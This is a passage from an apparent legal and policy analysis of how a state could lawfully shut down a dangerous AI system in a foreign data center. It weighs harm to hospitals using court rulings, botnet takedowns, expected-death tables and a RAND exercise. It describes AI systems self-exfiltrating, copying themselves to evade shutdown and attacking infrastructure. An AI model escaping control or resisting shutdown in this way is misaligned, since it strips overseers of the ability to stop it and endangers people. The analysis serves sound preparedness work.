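The Conseil d'État (2025), France's highest administrative court, issued the ruling most useful to a government facing an AI emergency. In May 2024, during deadly riots in New Caledonia, a French territory in the Pacific, the prime minister blocked the video app TikTok. France's emergency law provided for blocking only services that incited or glorified terrorism. The court nevertheless held that the executive may act without a specific statute in exceptional circumstances, including when events immediately threaten people's health or access to essential services.

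The court held that a complete block must be indispensable and temporary, and that officials may impose one only when no less restrictive technical means is immediately available. The block may last only as long as they need to find and implement such a means. The prime minister had good reason to act, but lost because the block was to continue until the disorder ended, even if a narrower measure became possible.

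These conditions suit a data center well. They would require H to reconnect the other tenants once technicians had isolated the AI system's servers, even if copies of the system were still running elsewhere. Self-defense and the plea of necessity would require the same.

Courts disagree about whether an unwritten power is enough to justify restricting online access. The Conseil d'État thought that its case law made the power sufficiently foreseeable. Its *In exceptional circumstances, the government may temporarily suspend access* dates that case law to the First World War. The ECOWAS Court required national legislation. A government with no law on AI shutdowns would therefore have a better chance of justifying one under the French approach.

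### When the shutdown and the AI system both threaten lives

Governments must protect life as well as speech. Under the European Court's case law, authorities that know or should know of a real and immediate risk to life must take reasonable steps to prevent it. V owes this duty to patients whose hospitals the AI system is attacking, and H owes it to patients whose hospitals depend on the site. The duty can therefore give V a reason for a shutdown and H a reason against it. It gives V no new right to act abroad. The International Court of Justice said in 2007 that states must stay within international law even when carrying out their duty to prevent genocide.

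In *Finogenov and Others v. Russia* (2011), the European Court considered the 2002 Moscow theater siege, in which gunmen held more than 900 hostages and security forces released a narcotic gas before storming the building. More than 120 hostages died, many as a result of the rescue. The Court accepted the decision to use the gas, because the hostages were in immediate danger of mass killing and the gas left them a good chance of survival. But it found that Russia had violated the right to life by preparing the evacuation and medical care badly. By the same reasoning, H might be justified in cutting connectivity and still be responsible for patients who died because nobody had warned the ambulance service.

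The comparison is weaker for patients whom the AI system did not threaten. The hostages were already in danger, but these patients would be safe if the site stayed online. Germany's Constitutional Court took a stricter view in 2006, when it struck down a law that let the air force shoot down hijacked passenger planes. It held that the state would be treating innocent passengers as mere objects to save others. A government could answer that a shutdown leaves each patient a chance of survival, and that the shutdown would work just as well if nobody died. This difference is real, but it matters less if officials expect 60 deaths and do nothing to reduce them.

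Derogation, the temporary suspension of some rights in an emergency, would solve few of these problems. The Covenant and the European Convention both allow it only when an emergency threatens the life of the nation, and only as far as the situation strictly requires. Neither lets a government suspend the right to life in peacetime. A government could suspend parts of freedom of expression, but that right already allows restrictions for public safety, so a well-designed shutdown might not need a derogation.

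### Whether V owes duties to patients in another country

In most of the cases above, governments restricted access on their own territory, but V's technicians would harm people in H and third state T, whom V does not govern. The European Convention protects people within a state's "jurisdiction", which usually means its territory, or a place or person abroad under its control. In *Banković* (2001), the European Court rejected a claim by victims of NATO's 1999 bombing of a television station in Belgrade, because bombing people from the air did not bring them within the attackers' jurisdiction. V could argue that a remote power cut gives it even less control over a patient in T than bombing gave those states over the people they bombed.

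Later cases have weakened that argument. In 2021, the Court held Russia responsible for the poisoning of Alexander Litvinenko in London, and in 2025 for harm from its military attacks in Ukraine, including in places it did not control. V could point out that Litvinenko's killers targeted him personally and that the attacks in Ukraine were part of a planned campaign to take territory, whereas patients in T would be unintended victims of a single measure.

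The UN Human Rights Committee takes a broader view. Its 2018 comment on the right to life says a state's duties extend to people abroad if its activities affect their lives in a direct and reasonably foreseeable way. V has foreseen the deaths, but it might dispute that the effect was direct, since the harm would pass through a data center and a hospital's computers. The United States has long held that the Covenant does not bind it outside its territory.

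Supporters of a narrow reading argue that a state cannot secure the rights of people it does not govern. V has no police or ambulances in T and cannot organize care there, which is a good reason not to require it to protect T's patients from every danger. But V can refrain from cutting off T's hospitals without any control over T, so the argument does not justify letting V endanger those patients itself. The broader reading is therefore more convincing for deaths than for lost speech or business, although V could not be sure that a court would adopt it.

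H would be in a different position if it ordered the shutdown, because the servers are on its territory. In 2023, the European Court let two people living abroad complain about British surveillance, because the interference with their communications had taken place in the United Kingdom. A hospital company in T that lost its connection could similarly argue that H had interfered with its data in H. The family of a patient who died in T might have a harder case, because the patient would have been harmed outside H, and in 2024 the Court refused to extend jurisdiction to people abroad affected by a state's greenhouse gas emissions.

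### Safeguards when officials have ten minutes

H could not hold a hearing for every tenant in ten minutes, but it could prepare for most of what the courts have required.

| Safeguard | Form it could take in a fast emergency |
|---|---|
| Clear legal basis | Parliament lists the permitted types of measure in advance and names who may order each one |
| Search for a narrower measure | The official asks the provider whether it can stop only the AI system's servers, and records the answer |
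| Assessment of collateral harm | Providers keep an up-to-date list of known essential services at each site |
| Notice | Hospitals receive an automatic warning when the shutdown begins, or earlier if the AI system cannot intercept it |
| Independent approval | A judge reviews the order within a day |
| Time limit | The other tenants' connections return at a fixed time unless an official renews the order with reasons |

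Advance authorization should be specific. A law that allowed "all necessary measures" would be quick to use but would give judges little to check. A specific law could let a duty officer stop an AI developer's servers but require a minister's approval to disconnect a whole site. Courts already authorize some technical operations in advance, such as the seizure of botnets (networks of hijacked computers).

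Turkey's law had a workable procedure for urgent cases. A prosecutor could order a block immediately but had to send the order to a judge within 24 hours. The judge then had 24 hours to decide, and the prosecutor had to lift the block if the judge refused to approve it. The European Court's objection was to the lack of control over how far a block could spread. Under a similar rule, a judge reviewing H's order should ask both whether the AI system was dangerous and why the other tenants were still offline.

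A time limit also has to work in practice. Under Turkish law, a block lapsed if prosecutors dropped the case. Yıldırım understood that they had done so in March 2011, but 13 months later he told the European Court that he still could not reach his site. *Deliberately forgotten* (Rosson and Anthonio, 2026) reports that shutdowns with no end date are becoming more common each year. Reconnecting a data center automatically when an order expired would be safe only if technicians could keep the AI system's machines isolated. Otherwise, officials would need to renew the order, perhaps every hour, and explain why a narrower measure was still impossible.

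Later review cannot replace these precautions. Verfassungsblog (2025) notes that under France's doctrine of exceptional circumstances, judges traditionally review a measure only after the government has taken it. While the TikTok block was in force, a judge refused to suspend it, partly because the applicants had not shown immediate, concrete harm to themselves, according to the Conseil d'État's *TikTok in New Caledonia*. The block ended on May 29, 2024, and the Conseil d'État annulled the decision to impose it about ten months later. A hospital that had lost its patients' records could probably show such harm, if it could reach a judge in time. For patients who had already died, a later ruling could only establish responsibility and perhaps lead to compensation. People in T would also need access to that review, because they cannot vote out the government that ordered the shutdown.

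## What botnet takedowns show about collateral harm

Police and technology companies have been disabling hostile software on other people's computers for more than a decade, usually with a court order and often in several countries at once. Botnet takedowns are the closest practical precedent for what acting state V would attempt, because botnets run on machines that innocent people also use. In one takedown, Microsoft accidentally cut off about 1.8 million customers of an internet company. In two others, police changed software on hundreds of thousands of infected computers without any reported damage.

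### How a botnet works, and four ways to stop one

Criminals build a botnet by infecting computers with malicious software (malware) that lets them control the machines as a group, usually without the owners' knowledge. The infected machines regularly contact control servers for instructions, such as to send spam, steal passwords or install ransomware. Operators often hide the main server behind relays. In the Emotet botnet, the first relays were typically web servers that the criminals had broken into, so both the relays and the infected computers belonged to innocent people.

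Investigators have four main ways to stop a botnet:

- They can seize the domain names that infected machines use to find the control servers. A court orders the registry, which keeps the master list of names, to transfer them.
- They can seize the servers or switch them off, usually through police in the country where the servers are.
- They can redirect traffic so that infected machines contact a substitute server. In the U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. v. Levashov* (2017), the government asked a court to make two registries do this to the Kelihos botnet.
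- They can remove the malware remotely by sending infected machines a file that deletes it.

Of the takedown methods, only remote removal changes anything on the owners' computers, but seizing domain names can do more harm than remote removal if lawful users depend on the same names.

### How Microsoft cut off No-IP's customers

No-IP, a Nevada company, gives customers a permanent name for a computer whose numeric internet address keeps changing. People use it to reach home security cameras, office machines and small websites. In 2014, criminals were also using it to communicate with computers infected by two families of malware. *Microsoft takes on global cybercrime epidemic in tenth malware disruption* (Boscovich, 2014) reports that Microsoft had detected that malware more than 7.4 million times in a year.

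Microsoft sued No-IP for negligence in federal court on June 19 and asked for an order without telling the company. On June 26, a judge agreed to give Microsoft control of 23 No-IP domains. The criminals used some of the hostnames (individual names) under those domains, and millions of lawful customers used others. Microsoft planned to send lookups for the criminals' hostnames to its own servers and answer the rest normally. On paper, the order allowed it to block only the malicious hostnames (Ullrich, 2014, *Microsoft No-IP Takedown*).

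Microsoft's takeover of No-IP's domains disrupted service on the first day, June 30, 2014. *Details on Microsoft Takeover* (No-IP, 2014) blames misconfigured Microsoft servers that could not handle No-IP's usual billions of lookups a day. Customers' cameras and websites were still running, but nobody could find them. Microsoft blamed a "technical error" and said it had restored all service by 6 a.m. the next day, according to *Microsoft Insists That No-IP 'Outage' Was Due To A 'Technical Error'* (Techdirt, 2014). No-IP said that was false. It got 22 domains back on July 2 and the last on July 3. *No-IP Domain System Users Return Online After Microsoft Takedown* (Lemos, 2014) reports that some users waited nearly a week for service.

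Microsoft and No-IP gave very different accounts of how many hostnames were affected. Krebs on Security (2014) reported that Microsoft told the court criminals were using more than 18,400 hostnames, but that No-IP could find only about 2,000 of them still active. No-IP first estimated that four million hostnames were offline, or about 2,000 for each active malicious one, and later raised the figure to nearly five million, belonging to 1.8 million customers. No-IP had a reason to emphasize the damage, but Microsoft gave no count and referred only to "some customers" and later "a number of" them. EFF, an American digital rights group, compared 18,000 malicious names with five million lawful ones and called the seizure "99.6% overbroad".

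Most of the harm was probably inconvenience or lost business, but some customers relied on No-IP for people's safety. No-IP (2014) quoted a man who could not check the camera he used to watch over his aging father. The companies settled on July 9. Microsoft dropped the case and accepted that No-IP's owner had not knowingly helped the criminals. Both agreed to disable the malicious names permanently. The other terms are confidential, according to The Register's *What's that burning tire smell?* (2014), so it is not publicly known whether Microsoft paid anything.

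EFF argues that Microsoft could have avoided the outage by telling No-IP first. Microsoft feared that the criminals would move if they learned of the case, but that did not justify keeping it from No-IP. Microsoft had suggested to the court that the domains might have no lawful users, and nobody from No-IP was there to correct it. Microsoft responded that No-IP had done too little about repeated reports of abuse. A co-founder of the security company CrowdStrike disagreed, telling Krebs on Security that No-IP had always been very responsive to researchers and police.

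In the invented example, V would run a similar risk if its technicians broke into the provider's control plane to stop the AI system's 500 servers. They would be operating unfamiliar software that every tenant depends on. If there were a one-in-ten chance that they disconnected the whole site by mistake, which V expects would kill 20 people, the expected deaths from this narrow measure would be 2 instead of 0. The risk should be much lower if the provider's own staff stop the servers.

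Seizing domain names is not always so damaging. Microsoft had earlier seized names belonging to the Zeus and Citadel botnets. According to CircleID (2014), only the criminals used those names, so the public suffered no collateral damage, although some researchers may have lost access to data.

### Emotet and Qakbot

In January 2021, police in several countries took over Emotet, a botnet that criminals used to install ransomware and other malware. Police outside the United States had gained lawful access to control servers in their own countries. On one of these servers, they replaced an Emotet update with their own file, and infected computers downloaded it as a routine update. An FBI agent explains in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Application for a Warrant by Telephone or Other Reliable Electronic Means* (2021) that the file changed the malware's encryption keys and its list of servers.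 The computers then contacted police servers that gave no further orders, and the criminals could no longer reach the infected computers.

The FBI used a more elaborate version of this method against Qakbot in August 2023. According to the warrant application (U.S. Department of Justice, 2023), agents planned to use Qakbot's own commands and keys to take over its first layer of relays, lock out the criminals and route all traffic to an FBI server. Infected machines checked in every one to four minutes, and the server would then send them a command to download an uninstaller.

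The list of countries for Emotet comes from *World's most dangerous malware EMOTET disrupted through global action* (2021), by Eurojust, the European Union's agency for judicial cooperation. The list for Qakbot comes from the U.S. Department of Justice's *Qakbot Malware Disrupted in International Cyber Takedown*.

| | Emotet (2021) | Qakbot (2023) |
|---|---|---|
| Infected computers | About 1.6 million, more than 45,000 of them in the United States | About 700,000, some 200,000 of them in the United States |
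| Countries taking part | Netherlands, Germany, United States, United Kingdom, France, Lithuania, Canada, Ukraine | United States, France, Germany, Netherlands, United Kingdom, Romania, Latvia |
| Legal authority | Police access to servers under their own countries' laws, plus US warrants for computers in the United States | US warrant for computers in the United States, with action by partner countries |
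| Testing of the removal files | The US application mentions none | The FBI tested both files extensively and reviewed their source code |
| Reported damage to owners' computers | None | None |

The US warrants relied on a rule that lets one judge authorize remote searches of damaged computers in five or more court districts. Without it, agents might need a separate warrant in each district. The FBI requested the Emotet warrants only as a precaution, in case a court decided that the foreign police were acting jointly with FBI agents.

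A US warrant does not settle whether changing computers abroad is lawful. The Qakbot uninstaller also went to computers in other countries, and the criminals' database recorded infections in 230 countries over four years, according to Shadowserver's *Qakbot Historical Bot Infections Special Report* (2023). Only seven countries took part in the operation, and the FBI's warrant application gave no legal basis for changing computers in the others. If their governments raised no objection, V could cite the case as a sign that states tolerate small, harmless changes to machines on their territory, but it would not help V justify disconnecting a hospital.

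The absence of reported damage is encouraging but weak evidence. Techdirt's *FBI, Federal Judge Agree Fighting Botnets Means Allowing The FBI To Remotely* reports that, according to an FBI source, the Qakbot victims would not learn that agents had fixed their computers, although the Justice Department said partner organizations would help notify victims. An owner who didn't know about the operation would have no reason to blame the FBI for a crash. In the No-IP case, by contrast, customers noticed at once, and the company had a strong reason to count those affected.

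A faulty removal file could also be dangerous. In *Testimony of Paul Vixie*, the internet engineer Vixie (2014) told a US Senate committee that an earlier botnet, Conficker, had infected medical equipment, including patient monitors in operating theaters. In 2024, one bad file from CrowdStrike disabled many hospital computers. The FBI's testing of the Qakbot files was therefore an important safeguard, but only the FBI's own account of those tests is public.

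### What made some takedowns precise

The operation against the Emotet botnet took two years to plan, according to Packet Storm's *Emotet*. Microsoft spent eight years tracking and planning against Necurs, a botnet that had infected more than nine million computers, before acting with partners in 35 countries.

They used much of that time to learn how the botnet worked. Only infected computers had the keys to communicate with Qakbot's servers, so the FBI could send them the uninstaller without knowing who owned them or what else they did. Microsoft had to sort millions of lawful names from thousands of malicious ones while customers waited for an answer. V would do best to look for something that only the AI system's machines share, such as the developer's account. It could then stop those machines without first identifying every hospital at the site.

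Partners in the countries where the equipment was located made lawful access possible. Such partners were also essential against Conficker, which generated 50,000 possible domain names a day under 110 national domain endings. Investigators had to block or register those names before the criminals could use them, and almost all the national registries helped. Vixie, who had taken part in several takedowns, told the senators that when one company, agency or country acts alone, the result has "usually been catastrophe". This was his judgment, and he gave no count of failures, but the No-IP seizure two weeks before his testimony fitted the description.

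The police who took down Emotet also began with a step they could reverse. Their file first cut the criminals off but left the malware in place. Hasherezade and Segura of the security company Malwarebytes examined the file's code and found that it was set to uninstall the malware three months later, on April 25, 2021. The delay gave owners time to look for other malware that Emotet had installed, which the police file did not remove, and gave the police time to correct a mistake. On April 25, the malware began removing itself from about one million computers, according to CRM Buyer's *Cybercops Scrub Botnet Software From Millions of Computers*. V could likewise have the provider halt the 500 servers first and leave any deletion until later.

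A 2011 case is even closer to the problem of the hospitals. A criminal gang had infected at least 600,000 computers with DNSChanger, malware that made them depend on the gang's servers to find websites. If police had just switched off those servers, the victims would have lost normal internet access. A court therefore appointed Vixie's employer to take over, and Vixie installed clean replacements before the investigators shut down the criminal system. V would do much the same if it waited for the hospitals to start their standby systems before disconnecting the site.

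### How often botnets come back

Since 2024, police have carried out many takedowns under one campaign, Operation Endgame. In its first phase, in May 2024, they took down more than 100 servers, seized over 2,000 domain names and arrested four people (Fortune, 2024). They took down about 300 more servers in May 2025. That November, they shut down more than 1,025 servers that supported three other criminal tools, according to Hackread's *Operation Endgame Disrupts SocGholish Malware Infrastructure*.

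The campaign was still running in 2026. According to Eurojust's *Operation Endgame continues* (2026), authorities from eight countries acted together between June 15 and 19. They seized over 300 servers and disrupted three more tools, Amadey, StealC and SocGholish (Witts, 2026, *Europol, Microsoft, And Industry Partners Recover 27 Million Stolen Credentials*). Earlier that month, the Dutch national cyber security center announced a separate operation against a botnet of at least 17 million devices (NCSC, 2026). The botnet's 200 control servers were all in the Netherlands, so Dutch authorities could act against them on their own territory.

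These announcements give the number of servers and arrests but no count of other customers who lost service. They are more useful as evidence of how long a takedown's effects last. *Operation ENDGAME Targets Initial Access Malware* (Riehle, 2025) reports that Trickbot and Bumblebee, two of six malware families that Hackread names from the 2024 phase, were targets again in 2025. Qakbot was also a target again, less than two years after the FBI's uninstaller. Securing Industry's *Operation ENDGAME cracks down on ransomware* reports that the 2025 phase was aimed at new variants and successor groups that had emerged since the earlier takedowns. Emotet was active again by November 2021, ten months after police took it over.

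At least a third of those six families therefore came back within a year. The true share may be higher, because police do not target every botnet that returns. There is no comparable figure for No-IP, since the criminals could move to another service. Criminal groups can sometimes rebuild after losing their servers unless police arrest them, according to KTVZ, an American television station that reported on the Emotet court records.

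A takedown that harms nobody can be worthwhile even if it stops a botnet for only ten months, and police can repeat it when the botnet returns. V could not treat a broad measure as repeatable, because disconnecting the site three times in a year, at 20 expected deaths each time, would kill an expected 60 people and might still not remove the AI system for good.

### Where the comparison with an AI system fails

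A botnet's malware follows fixed instructions, and its operators take time to notice a problem and agree on a response. Even so, the FBI asked to delay notifying Qakbot victims for 30 days, because the criminals might otherwise destroy evidence or change their behavior. A dangerous AI system might respond within minutes, so a slow, reversible first step could warn it.

The Emotet file also spread slowly, because a computer had to be switched on and contact the right server to receive it. By February 19, more than three weeks after the file's release, only about 2,000 of the more than 45,000 apparently infected computers in the United States had received it. The delay did not matter much, because police already controlled the servers and the remaining malware was no longer receiving commands from its operators. But a copy of an AI system that V missed might not need outside commands to keep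 operating.

V's task is easier in another respect. Botnets use a little computing power on each of a huge number of ordinary machines, whereas the AI system in the example needs 4,000 accelerators. Few sites could house it, and the provider knows which 500 servers it occupies, so V would not have to send a file to a million strangers' computers. This advantage would shrink if the system could also run on less powerful machines.

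Shutting down a dangerous AI system would be harder to test than a botnet takedown. The FBI could run its uninstaller on infected computers of its own and check what happened, but V could not safely try a shutdown on a working copy of the AI system. A test with harmless software would show only whether the provider's commands worked, not how the system would react.

V would also have far less time. Microsoft took control of No-IP's domains 11 days after going to court. A judge approved the Qakbot warrant by telephone and agents began the operation four days later, but the agents had already spent months or longer studying the botnet. If V discovered the AI system on Monday and had to stop it by Tuesday, V would not have time to study a foreign provider's control plane that way. The provider's engineers already know it, which is a practical reason to seek their help before attempting a break-in.

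## Whether the law requires the least harmful effective means

Acting state V may be able to stop the AI system with either a narrow measure or a broad one. Whether it must choose the narrow one depends on which body of law applies.

| Body of law | What triggers the test | What the harm is weighed against | Whose harm counts | Must V use a less harmful option? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-defense | An armed attack | The defensive aim, on the view of most scholars | Civilians and other states, including third states | It must prefer measures short of force, and then use no more force than the defense needs |
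| Countermeasures | A breach by host state H of a duty it owes V | The injury V has suffered | Mainly H, though a tribunal may consider other affected states | Not in general, but it should choose a reversible measure where possible |
| Plea of necessity | A grave and imminent peril to an essential interest | V's endangered interest; on a strict reading, nothing outweighs serious harm to another state's essential interest | The states to which V owes the obligation, and the international community | Yes, because the act must be the "only way" |
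| Law of armed conflict | An attack during an armed conflict | The concrete and direct military advantage V expects | Civilians of any nationality, and civilian objects | Yes, where one is feasible |
| Human rights law | An interference with a person's rights | A legitimate aim, such as saving lives | People within the state's jurisdiction; courts disagree about patients abroad | Yes, if it would achieve the aim |

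None of these tests is simply a duty to use the least harmful measure that works. The plea of necessity seems to come closest, but its wording causes a problem of its own.

### "Only way", "last resort" and "feasible"

Read literally, "only way" is stricter than a least-harm rule. If two measures would each stop the AI system, neither is the only way to do it, so V could not plead necessity for either. An arbitral tribunal came close to this reading when it rejected Argentina's plea of necessity for its response to the 2002 economic crisis because other responses had been available. In 2010, a committee of arbitrators reviewing the award objected that the tribunal had not addressed what "only way" meant. Governments can almost always respond to an economic crisis in more than one way, so they could rarely plead necessity under the literal reading. The committee described another possible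 reading, under which a state loses the plea only if it had a lawful option or one that would have been a less serious breach, but it did not choose between the two readings.

The second reading is close to a least-harm rule. V would breach H's sovereignty either by breaking into the control plane or by disconnecting the site. Disconnection would be a far more serious breach if patients died as a result, so V would have to try the break-in first. But the least serious breach is not always the least harmful act. A state might bankrupt hundreds of companies by breaching a minor trade agreement, while entering a foreign network for ten minutes could be a more serious breach and harm nobody.

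The International Law Commission's 2001 Articles use less strict wording for distress, which covers, for example, a pilot who enters foreign airspace without permission to save the passengers. The pilot needs to show only that there was "no other reasonable way", and the Commission explained that officials who have to save lives need some flexibility. V cannot plead distress to protect patients across a whole country, because the rule covers only the official and people in the official's care. But the contrast suggests that the Commission meant "only way" in the necessity rule to give governments less flexibility.

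In self-defense, the "last resort" test compares force with all measures short of force, not one use of force with another. If cutting connectivity and cutting power are both force, V must choose between them on proportionality. O'Meara adds that force need not be the only response, so V could have the provider stop the AI system's servers while V's own technicians prepared to disconnect the site. V would still have to show that the provider's help would not be enough.

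The law of armed conflict makes more allowance for cost and time than the plea of necessity does. An attacker must take all feasible precautions when choosing its weapons and methods, and governments generally understand "feasible" to mean practicable in the circumstances, including the military ones. If H's army were using the AI system to direct missiles, V's commander could reject a method that needed two days of negotiation with the provider. Under the plea of necessity, V would have to use a lawful alternative even if it were more expensive or less convenient.

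For countermeasures, measures that V can reverse are preferred, but these may not be the least harmful ones. V could fully restore the machines' connection after six hours, but a patient might have died in the meantime. Wiping the AI system's 500 servers instead might do permanent damage without affecting any other tenant.

### What counts as effective

All these duties depend on whether the less harmful option would work. In the example, V has a 70% chance of stopping the AI system by going through the provider and a 90% chance by cutting connectivity.

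Both V's lawyers and their opponents could quote O'Meara. A state may resort to force if the alternatives do not have a reasonable chance of countering the attack, and 70% looks like a reasonable chance. But O'Meara also writes that force is unnecessary where passive defenses, such as firewalls, can "reliably and completely" stop an attack, and a measure that fails three times in ten is not reliable. The two statements are consistent because the second describes a case in which force is clearly unnecessary and does not set a minimum. Neither settles whether force is necessary when the alternative has V's 70% chance of success.

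The arbitrators in the Argentine case posed almost the same problem. They imagined one measure that was 90% likely to be 90% effective but breached international law, and a lawful one that was 50% likely to be 60% effective. They left open whether a state that chose the first would lose the plea of necessity, and whether judges should use hindsight or only the information available at the time. In its commentary, the Commission favors the evidence reasonably available at the time, at least for deciding whether there was a peril. It would be odd to judge the alternatives by a different standard.

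Whether a gentler measure is "effective" is better judged by whether the harsher measure's extra chance of success is worth its extra harm, which depends on how many people will die if the AI system escapes. Two simpler definitions give bad results. If "effective" means having any reasonable chance of success, V would have to rely on the provider alone even if a failure would kill a million people. If it means being at least as likely to work as the harsher option, V could always cut the power, because that has a 95% chance of working and relying on the provider has a 90% chance. The duty to prefer a gentler measure would then disappear whenever a more destructive one was slightly more likely to succeed.

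### The options in expected deaths

Suppose the threat is certainly real. Let *H* (in italics to distinguish it from host state H) be the number of people who will die if V fails to stop the AI system.

V can also follow the two-step plan from the discussion of self-defense, working through the provider first and cutting connectivity if that fails. This plan causes 6 expected deaths among other users. But the delay gives the AI system time to copy itself. If disconnection then works only 50% of the time instead of 90%, both steps fail 15% of the time (half of the 30% of cases in which the provider step fails), which adds 0.15*H*.

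| V's plan | Total expected deaths | *H* = 30 | *H* = 200 | *H* = 500 | *H* = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work through the provider only | 0.3*H* | 9 | 60 | 150 | 300 |
| Try the provider, then cut connectivity | 6 + 0.15*H* | 10.5 | 36 | 81 | 156 |
| Cut connectivity at once | 20 + 0.1*H* | 23 | 40 | 70 | 120 |
| Cut power at once | 60 + 0.05*H* | 61.5 | 70 | 85 | 110 |

The best plan changes at three values of *H*:

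- **40:** Adding disconnection as a second step costs 6 expected deaths and saves 0.15*H*. Below 40, V should rely on the provider alone and accept the risk of failure.
- **280:** Disconnecting at once costs 14 more expected deaths than trying the provider first, and saves 0.05*H*.
- **800:** Cutting the power costs 40 more than cutting connectivity, and again saves 0.05*H*.

Near these values, trying the provider first and disconnecting at once lead to similar numbers of expected deaths. If 200 people would die, trying the provider first leads to 36 expected deaths and disconnecting at once to 40. V's estimates are too rough for a court to condemn it over a difference of four. Cutting the power would lead to 70, nearly twice as many as the best plan, and V could not so easily excuse that difference by pointing to rough estimates.

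Gruetzemacher proposes a looser threshold for the wider shutdowns in the framework described earlier. Officials could order a class of measures once the damage from the AI roughly equalled the damage those measures would cause. Gruetzemacher did not design this rule for choosing between measures at a single site, and it would work badly there because V would compare a broad measure with doing nothing, when V should compare it with the next gentlest plan. The rule would allow V to cut the power at about *H* = 60, with a total of 63 expected deaths, compared with 15 if V tried the provider first.

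The calculation also gives every death equal weight, which V's critics might reject. The people at risk from the shutdown are in H and third state T, while those it protects may all be in V. If a death in H or T counted twice as much as a death among the people V was protecting, all three thresholds would double, to 80, 560 and 1,600.

The least deadly plan is not necessarily lawful. The strict reading of the plea of necessity would protect T's hospitals no matter how large *H* was, and some of the lives saved might not count under the law of armed conflict. The figures are most useful in self-defense, where all those lives count in V's favor.

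### If the AI system copies itself faster

The figure of 280 depends heavily on the assumption that a delayed disconnection works half the time. The next table varies that chance and keeps the others fixed.

| Chance that a delayed disconnection works | Provider only | Provider, then connectivity | Connectivity at once | Power at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% (delay does no harm) | *H* below 22 | Above 22 | Never best | Never best |
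| 50% | Below 40 | 40 to 280 | 280 to 800 | Above 800 |
| 40% | Below 50 | 50 to 175 | 175 to 800 | Above 800 |
| 20% or less | Below 100 | Never best | 100 to 800 | Above 800 |

If the system copies itself slowly and more than about 22 lives are at stake, V should always try the provider first and disconnect the site only if that fails, even if a million lives are at stake. Disconnecting the site later is then as likely to work as disconnecting it at once, and V often won't need to do it. If the system copies itself quickly, this two-step plan becomes less useful. When the later disconnection has a 20% chance of working or less, V should disconnect the site at once if more than 100 lives are at stake, and otherwise not disconnect it at all.

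Faster copying therefore strengthens the case for immediate disconnection when many lives are at stake, but it also makes V's fallback less worthwhile when few are. It does not strengthen the case for the power cut over immediate disconnection, because neither plan involves a delay.

V can influence the chance in the first column. If V gets the carriers ready to disconnect the site and only then approaches the provider, the gap between the two attempts might be minutes instead of hours. A government that could have arranged this and did not would have a weak excuse for skipping the narrow measure. But the preparations might alert the AI system if it can read the carriers' messages.

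### The Robot Insurgency exercise

A government in a crisis is unlikely to have figures this neat. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports how players responded to a similar emergency while acting as members of the committee of top national security officials that advises the US president. RAND ran this scenario, "Robot Insurgency", four times with different groups, beginning in spring 2025. Each run was designed to last two hours and required no preparation.

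In the first half, a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knew who was behind it. In the second half, set a week later, the players learned that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack. The agents had since spread around the world and begun taking over factories.

Every group doubted that the United States could shut down such systems on a wide scale, which seems to be at least partly why the players preferred narrow measures. They wanted to know how to switch off the riskiest systems and leave the rest running. They also wanted a list of vulnerable infrastructure to take offline before the attacker reached it.

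The players also said, however, that uncertainty about further attacks would make them favor more aggressive responses, including preventive steps that were themselves disruptive. This is consistent with the calculation above, in which a larger *H* justifies a broader measure. But the calculation also requires an estimate of the harm the measure would cause, which the players did not have. They expected their emergency measures to have significant effects on society and asked for more detail about them.

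They also looked for "no-regret" steps that would make sense whether the attacker was China, a terrorist group or an AI system. One was to isolate data centers that the attacker might have compromised. That may be right whoever the attacker is, but it could still be wrong for the other tenants. In the example, V expects 20 deaths if it disconnects the site, and under this approach it might do so on suspicion alone. Officials would have good reason to call the step "no-regret" only if they knew that no hospital depended on the building, or that every hospital that did had a working standby system.

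Once the players knew they faced AI agents, every group wanted to counterattack but was unsure how. Their ideas ranged from isolating one infected data center to using electromagnetic pulse weapons. They wanted plans for targeted shutdowns that would avoid catastrophic effects on US residents, and said the country had not done the thinking needed to produce them. Any such plan would need to give the same attention to patients abroad.

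The exercise is limited evidence of what a real government would do. Smith and colleagues' figures for each run add up to 50 players, of whom only 17 were current or former government officials and 33 were analysts. The players never had to choose between measures with stated death tolls, and they knew that no patient would die. The exercise is better evidence of what officials would want to know. A government could collect much of that information before a crisis, including which systems officials could switch off separately.

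### Whether gradual escalation defeats itself

Trying the least harmful measure first may be a mistake when an AI system can adapt, because a failed attempt warns the system and gives it time to copy itself. Gruetzemacher describes a brief "self-exfiltration window", when a capable system has escaped control but still depends on machines that people can identify. A broad measure could end the danger during that window but might achieve little afterwards.

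O'Meara, however, advises states to limit their first cyber response until they understand the full threat, because a court or other governments might later find a stronger response disproportionate. V would then be under the most legal pressure to hold back just when a broad measure was most likely to work. Automating the response would not easily solve this, because O'Meara notes that a state may have difficulty meeting its duty to identify the attacker if its automatic defenses do more than block an intrusion.

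Gruetzemacher's plan nevertheless relies on step-by-step escalation against hostile systems. The idea comes from nuclear strategy, where each step shows resolve and leaves the opponent a chance to back down. Gruetzemacher uses it mainly to match each measure to the danger and to require more senior approval for harsher measures. Those are good reasons for having steps, but they do not require V to take every one in order. A minister could approve disconnection at the start if there was evidence that a milder step would give the system time to escape.

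The objection also depends on V knowing where the system is running. If there is an even chance of a hidden copy, as in the earlier example, every plan is half as likely to end the threat but does the same harm to other users. All three thresholds then double if the copy would kill just as many people. If the chance of such a copy is 90%, the thresholds become ten times as high, and V should not disconnect the site at once unless more than 2,800 lives are at stake.

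A system that copies itself quickly is also more likely to have done so before anyone noticed. OpenAI's agents had eight days on Hugging Face's machines before the alert that led to their discovery, and a system that needed only minutes to copy itself would probably have spread long before then. V might then be disconnecting hospitals to prevent copying that had already happened.

However, not knowing whether copies exist does not prove that they do. V might have network records showing that nothing as large as the system's weights had left the site. V's case for skipping the provider is therefore strongest if V has evidence that the system has not already escaped and that delay would let it escape.

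## Weighing an uncertain catastrophe against certain harm to essential services

The calculations so far assume that people will certainly die unless acting state V stops the AI system, but a real government would seldom know that. If V disconnects the site in host state H, hospitals in H and third state T will almost certainly lose service, and investigators could later try to count the dead. If V does nothing, the AI system might kill a vast number of people or nobody.

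### The break-even probability

Suppose the AI system has harmed nobody yet. The provider has refused to help, so V must either cut the site's connectivity or do nothing. If the system keeps running, it will kill 100,000 people with probability *p* and nobody otherwise.

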